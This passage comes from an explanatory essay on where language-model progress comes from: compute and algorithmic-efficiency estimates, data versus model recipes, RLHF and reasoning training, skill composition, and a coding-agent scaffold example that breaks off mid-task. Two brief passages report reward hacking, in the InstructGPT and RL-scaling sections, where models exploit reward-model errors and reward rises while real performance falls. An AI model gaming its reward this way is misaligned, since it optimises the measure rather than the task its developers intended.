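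The largest advertised gains are harder to attribute. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this gain also reflects sparser expert layers and better data and training methods. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports five times the output speed of other leading open models at similar accuracy, but those models differ from Nemotron in much more than their attention layers.

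Speed also depends on how the model is used. The developers of Mellum 2, a model for code editors, tested several hybrids on short inputs from one user at a time. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), all of them were substantially slower than a pure-attention model of the same size, partly because the available software ran attention more efficiently.

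## How much progress comes from design, data and compute

Language models have improved through new designs, better data and more compute, usually all at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. On those figures, better methods contribute about as much as scaling. But researchers usually estimate efficiency gains as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, and recent experiments suggest that much of this remainder also depends on compute.

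### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match its benefit. If a new optimiser reaches the same loss as the old one with half the compute, its gain is 2. Most earlier studies gave each improvement a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gain as a function f(C) that can vary with the size of the training run. Training the new way with C ÷ f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training the old way with C.

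Suppose that the loss of two designs falls towards the same floor, E, as compute grows:

old design: L = E + a / C^α

new design: L = E + b / C^β

After subtracting E, each curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and its exponent sets how steeply it falls. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant that depends on a, b and β. If the exponents are equal, C drops out. The new line is then parallel to the old one, and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gain keeps growing. In the invented example below, both new designs start with a gain of 4, but the steeper one doubles its gain with every tenfold increase in compute.

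| Compute used by the old design (FLOP) | Gain from a parallel shift | Gain from a steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4 | 4 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 16 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 64 |
| 10²² | 4 | 256 |

The steeper line is a scale-dependent innovation, an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used.

### The estimate of 22,000

The best-known estimate of total progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training data and publication year. The formula assumes that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady exponential rate. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

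This rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Even on this estimate, compute contributed more than better methods. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

They call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and their data doesn't directly show a gain of even 10,000. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. It estimates that the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), but it assumes that switching to a transformer cuts the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it can hardly detect a gain that depends on scale.

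Whitfill (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as equally good, but some have better methods than others, and each decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work. A laboratory with excellent methods may stop at a modest dataset because it is already ahead. The fit then attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also have the most data, the bias is reversed. In one set of simulations with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

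The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Whitfill's first guess is that they may have overstated the growth rate ninefold. Because growth compounds, applying this correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

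Later studies of released models face the same difficulty. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the best model rose almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 77 percent of the earlier best model's performance to compute and 88 percent of the later one's.

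Mertens and colleagues use Llama 2 70B as their early leader, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. GPT-4 probably used far more compute, so starting from it would make the growth in compute look smaller. Methods also mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, which they credit about equally to shared progress and to developers' own techniques (which could include learning from a larger model). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a very wide range of rates of improvement, but had too little data to test whether the gains depended on scale.

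### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers set both the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed one part at a time in a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is poor by modern standards. Applying normalisation before each attention layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The reduction was 1.67 for a modern optimiser compared with plain gradient descent, and 1.44 for rotary position encodings compared with the original fixed ones. The common schedules for adjusting the learning rate differed by less than 5 percent.

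The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a measured gain of a factor of 7.9, compared with a product of 21.7. Four changes made since 2017 gave 1.33 together, compared with a product of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The parts of a modern transformer suit one another, so removing one can reduce performance by more than that part adds on its own. Ablations like those in the original transformer paper may therefore overstate what each component contributed.

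Including estimates from other studies for expert layers (2), better datasets (3) and tokenisers (1.6) brings the total at small scale to about 76, far below 22,000. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. The transformer's loss, minus the floor, scaled as compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grew with scale, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. A transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of −0.089, so the changes made since 2017 barely affected the exponent.

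They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Expert layers and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares add up only as logarithms. The first two rows, both scale-dependent, make up 88 percent.

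Rebalancing is the correction that led to Chinchilla. Under the earlier rule of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. The later rule multiplies both by a little over three. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction yields almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute and about a 7-fold gain at 10²³ FLOP. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody fixed the rule until 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference while models were small, and finding it took many expensive training runs. The 3.7 figure assumes that developers followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

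The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher. The extrapolation for LSTMs is even longer. A 352-fold gain means that an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the transformer, more than ten million times the compute used for the largest LSTM in the experiment.

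Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total gain greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the lines' coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more reliable than the total.

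Tuning could also change the slopes. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. Epoch AI doesn't regard the result as a "slam-dunk argument", while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. That conclusion seems right about the direction of the effect, but Epoch AI's caution seems right about its size.

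Older summaries of the work quote different figures. Epoch AI's essay, based on the first version, gives a total of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The 2026 revision no longer supports that close match with Ho and colleagues' 22,000. It reports a remaining gap of a factor of 6.5, found by dividing 22,000 by 3,360. That gap is too small, because the 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023 and Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000 from 2014. Halving every eight months from 2012 would give about 93,000, which leaves a gap of a factor of about 28. Better data, untested methods, errors in the slopes and Whitfill's bias could all account for part of this gap.

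### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of progress ambiguous. Byrnes imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, progress over those seven years is about 39 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but zero when measured against the 2018 transformer.

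Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own curves. They take a series of transformers with expert layers, each with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, because the expert layers provide a constant gain of a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but the 63 percent rate depends on growing compute. A forecaster who extends it into the future is assuming that this growth will continue, and may mistake the forecast for one about new inventions.

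A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data should in principle allow a way around this. If models from different years used similar compute, any improvement among them must come from something else. But compute rises so closely with publication date in the data that the comparison is very noisy. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence against predicting future progress from past progress.

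### Data against model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets, and they measured loss, which is a poor way to judge datasets. A model trained on textbooks may be worse at predicting ordinary web pages but much better at answering exam questions. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to account for a gain that large.

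Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best version of the argument. He points out that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on this data, and Surge AI, a company that supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion. However, this spending only shows what developers expect from the data, which may still help only a little.

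An experiment published in September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their revision, tested data and design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, meaning the design together with the optimiser and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much more carefully filtered. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

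At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset had a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a gain of 3.7. The dataset gain probably reflects the quality of the text more than its quantity, because a run of this size uses roughly 6 billion tokens, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and even the 2019 dataset had about 9 billion.

The researchers also concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. In a grid of every recipe with every dataset, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. The measured joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the roughly 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give. If scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, purely additive effects would make the gains multiply. So either the relationship isn't linear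 or the two improvements partly overlap, much as the transformer's components did.

The balance could easily shift in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it a lot. A frontier model may do better with a larger, messier collection than with many passes through a small, clean one. Many design changes also mainly keep large runs stable or affordable, and experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP don't measure that benefit. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly use ordinary English prose. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and they ran each cell of the grid only once.

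Epoch AI observed in its February 2026 essay that the capabilities of much larger models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do, because the gains from those designs grow only as compute grows.

These results partly support recombination, because a dataset is a component. But a filtered web scrape is very different from the new arrangements of parts that supporters of recombination usually have in mind.

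### Improvements that efficiency figures miss

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, sorts the improvements into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning method, such as designs and optimisers. Apart from the transformer itself, Byrnes puts the total since 2018 at probably less than 10.
- Methods that make long inputs practical. Byrnes thinks these are very important but has no figure for them.
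- Tuning for particular hardware. This takes constant work but has a ceiling, since a processor can't be more than fully busy.
- Better data, including material from paid experts and outputs from stronger models.
- Changes that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture well, such as RLHF, training in reasoning, image input and tools.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, down about 600-fold from about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests splitting the 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the learning method, 2.5 for hardware tuning and 8 for data. Many other sets of factors also multiply to 600, so this split is a plausible guess.

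After commenters objected to the first version of the essay, Byrnes raised the estimate for the first group from 3–5 to 10. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A co-author of that study replied that it covers only the period up to 2023. The commenter who listed the techniques also supplied figures that support Byrnes on hardware, showing that large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their processors' peak speed, with no steady rise. Another commenter argued that the fifth group belongs in the efficiency figures after all, because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it.

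If the fifth group does count, most published rates are too low for recent years. Epoch AI found too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to estimate a trend. Its best guess for all of training is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Epoch AI says this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
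|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss against an LSTM, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | about 2.1 |
| Yearly datasets and recipes, tested in small models | Easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | about 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data and later stages | about 10 |

The rates differ partly because they describe different things. The lowest is the only one researchers measured directly at fixed compute, and it also leaves out the most. Epoch AI's rate is the most relevant to current systems but is based on the least data.

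### One large combination

The evidence suggests that the transformer, whose main parts already existed, mattered more than all other changes to pretraining combined up to 2023. It accounts for 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But in the smallest models, its gain was a factor of only about 6 (the combined gain of 7.9 divided by the 1.33 from later changes). The other factor of about 60 appears only with scale, and most of it is extrapolated. We would expect this pattern if design and compute are complements.

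In principle, a developer could have made up for the older design with more compute, so design and compute were not perfect complements. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the compute of notable models. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 352 in about four years, so developers who had stayed with LSTMs would have matched the transformers of 2023 in about 2027. In practice they would probably have taken longer, because recurrent networks use parallel hardware poorly, which FLOP counts don't measure.

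New designs may be able to do more at fixed compute than the history of the transformer suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that developers may have found designs that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for designs that work well with little compute, and they couldn't have tested a design that needed far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, researchers might search in a different direction and find gains that nobody has looked for. The small-scale experiment on data gives this some support, since six years of better datasets and recipes improved efficiency about 15-fold at fixed compute. By comparison, compute that grows 4.1 times a year increases almost 5,000-fold in six years.

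## Reinforcement learning added to language models

Most published efficiency figures cover pretraining but not what developers do to a model afterwards. Since 2022, a large part of that later work has been reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers have applied it to language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reasoning training, which rewards correct answers.

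### The three parts of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines a pretrained language model, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers had already used such reward models with reinforcement learning on other problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and an existing algorithm trained the agent to earn high predicted rewards. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. Teaching a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand, took about an hour.

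The idea of learning a reward from comparisons predates the work of Christiano and colleagues, who describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

Others applied the method to text summaries in 2019 and 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it at OpenAI to GPT-3, mostly using prompts from OpenAI's customers. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

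1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A 6-billion-parameter language model, altered to output a single number, learned to score replies in line with these rankings.
3. A general-purpose algorithm called PPO trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

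The second step splits each ranking into pairs. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₁ is the score of the reply that the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first reply. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model reverses the scores, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, and the loss for the ranking is the average of the losses for those pairs.

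In the third step, the algorithm maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + γ log π(t)

The first term is the reward for reply y to prompt x. The second term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from the fine-tuned model from the first step. In it, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it. If β were 0.1, for example, a reply that had become 20 times as likely would lose 0.3 from its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and without it the algorithm can find odd replies that score well because of the reward model's errors. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, t.

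RLHF is a clear case of recombination, since all three main parts existed by 2020. The two extra terms were still needed to fit the parts together.

### What people preferred, and what that measures

The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If both base models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one needed about 135 times the pretraining compute. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

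This result measures how well the replies suited the people who judged them. GPT-3 is a base model, which continues text, so it often failed to give a suitable reply. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story. So some of the difference comes from GPT-3 not doing what the user wanted, even when it could. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT 85 percent of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71 percent of the time over GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3 with examples.

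The preferences don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one or could solve equally hard problems. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several tests with fixed answers, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss, but Ouyang and colleagues still found InstructGPT behind GPT-3 on some of these tests. The smallest InstructGPT also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness. The small group of judges agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and more than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. New contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the result doesn't depend on the original group.

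Some of the improvement came from the written demonstrations in the first step, before any reinforcement learning. The small model's success casts some doubt on the suggestion in Epoch AI's essay that RLHF would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Step-by-step text and checkable answers

Reasoning training keeps the pretrained model and the reinforcement learning algorithm but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. It also adds another existing component, step-by-step text. Researchers had known since 2022 that large models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

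Its simplest version, R1-Zero, uses no human demonstrations. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first. A rule then checks the final answer against the known one, or a compiler runs the code against tests. (A second reward, for the right format, is left out here.) The algorithm compares each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

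If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write text like the correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

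R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model developing its own reasoning strategies. But accuracy jumped at about step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length, and the model began using "wait" frequently at about the same time. Some of the gain therefore came from more compute per answer.

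However, extra compute per answer does little without reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacks that training, scored 9.3 percent on the same test, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to only 13.4 percent.

The size of the base model mattered too. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Models of 32 billion parameters and above improved substantially. A 7-billion-parameter model that another developer, Qwen, had specialised for mathematics also improved, reaching 22.3 percent on the AIME against 7.9 percent for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. This recombination therefore seems worth trying only after scaling, although suitable pretraining data can apparently make up for some of the missing size.

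### Training a small model directly or teaching it

DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one copy directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another by distillation, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples it had generated with the help of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation |
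|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test and used far less compute to train the small model. As with DistilBERT, however, this excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which here has 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

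### What reasoning training was worth in pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and divided that by the compute GPT-4o actually used. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models, it was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of 10. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on.

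The figure includes the benefit of longer answers. In Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the training and half to extra thinking during use. Since the gains multiply, a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. Longer answers also take much more compute, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who instead used ten times as much compute for pretraining would get a model with about three times as many parameters, so its answers would take about three times as much compute.

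Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit the curve to and had to guess which base model some reasoning models came from. The choice of tests also favours reasoning, because benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check. About 10 percent of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and gains were slight in creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. They suggest that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer on some benchmarks. This is compatible with Ho's earlier estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, but not with the 352 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

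### Creating ability or bringing it out

Reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the model learned in pretraining. In that case, the base model limits what the combination can do, and raising that limit takes more pretraining or better data. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the combination could be far more capable than either part alone.

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from repeated sampling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

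pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. It solves about one problem if it gets a single try at each, and about 92 if it gets 256. Suppose reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The new model scores about 60 times higher than the base model with one try per problem, but lower with 256.

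Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Of the 25 hardest questions that the base model got right in a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

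Later work mostly agrees about short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though problems this easy leave little room for new ability to show. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets every one wrong, which excludes problems where it merely ran out of tokens. Most gains were in finishing answers and in reliability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites studies that found backtracking and self-checking in base models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its training data also included this kind of text.

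*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view using problems with many steps. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 30-step solution about once in a billion attempts, which is too rare to observe by sampling in practice. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model completes the same solution about 21 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning has then only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet the model can solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

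If this argument is right, the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because "what the base model could already do" depends on how many attempts are allowed and how long the problem is. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Yue and colleagues also tested fairly small models after limited training, and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. The other 2026 result on school mathematics hints that it might, since 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent after training had seemed to level off.

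### Whether a model can combine its own skills

The same dispute is more clearly defined for skills. If a model can do A and B separately, reinforcement learning might teach it to do A and then B, which would be recombination inside a single model.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested problems made of several small calculations, each using the result of the one before. When the fine-tuning data included some chains of two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation individually.

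That conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also reported positive results from reinforcement learning alone. Its models learned to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. They then solved problems with more numbers and with expression structures absent from training, but some lopsided structures remained hard for them.

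Training directly on combined problems works more reliably. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and tested the models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent when trained on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined problems also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combinations.

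Skills that work perfectly alone may fail when combined. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught frozen models separate skills, such as shifting a row of digits or swapping neighbouring ones, by adding small blocks of learned input rather than by reinforcement learning. When a model used two blocks in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent. When it wrote out the first result and applied the second skill in another call, accuracy was between 88 and 100 percent. The written result gave the second skill an input in the form it needed, and step-by-step text may help reasoning models for the same reason.

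Most of these experiments suggest that a model with the component skills still needs some practice combining them, after which it can manage longer combinations. The experiments used small models and artificial problems, so it is uncertain how well this pattern holds for the largest models.

### Scaling up the new stage

Once the combination worked, developers scaled it up. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would mean that 18 months of improvement came entirely from training after pretraining. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have used the newer GPT-4.1, in which case pretraining would account for some of the improvement. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on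 scaling up the later stages of training with a smaller model.

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that can be checked reliably, and these are harder to find than text. More than 35 companies now sell training environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. A copy of a website for models to practise on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One automated pipeline started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Where no program can check the answer, developers have to rely on reward models, whose flaws a language model can learn to exploit. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

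Few compute figures are public. DeepSeek spent 147,000 processor-hours on R1, worth about $294,000 at rental prices. At the processors' full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would be roughly a sixth of the pretraining compute given by the usual formula. Real runs fall well short of full speed, so the true share was probably below a tenth. Kourabi and Patel estimate that all training after pretraining used about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining for Qwen, and under 5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They believe Google raised its share for Gemini 3, but that it remained small compared with other laboratories' shares. These analysts' estimates date from January 2026 and don't include percentages for OpenAI or Anthropic.

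Low shares like these let reinforcement learning compute grow very quickly for a while. A laboratory that raises it from 5 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent has increased it 20-fold, but its total training compute has less than doubled. A forecaster who watched only the total would see little change and might credit the resulting gains to a new idea. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

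## Tools and scaffolds around a fixed model

A scaffold, unlike reinforcement learning, leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so researchers can directly test how much tools and memory add to a finished model.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges the wrong price for stays that run past the end of a month, and someone asks a language model to fix it. A bare model can't see the program, so it can only guess at the cause and write code that may not fit. With a scaffold like the one that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the work could go like this:

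1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of each tool, such as searching files, reading a file, editing it and running a command. The model writes a short plan: find the price calculation, correct it, run the tests.
2. The model calls the search tool with the word "nights". The scaffold runs the search and adds the matching lines to the next prompt.
3. The model opens the right file and sees that the program subtracts one day of the month from another. For a stay from 27 February to 2 March 2026, it gets 2 − 27 = −25 nights instead of 3.
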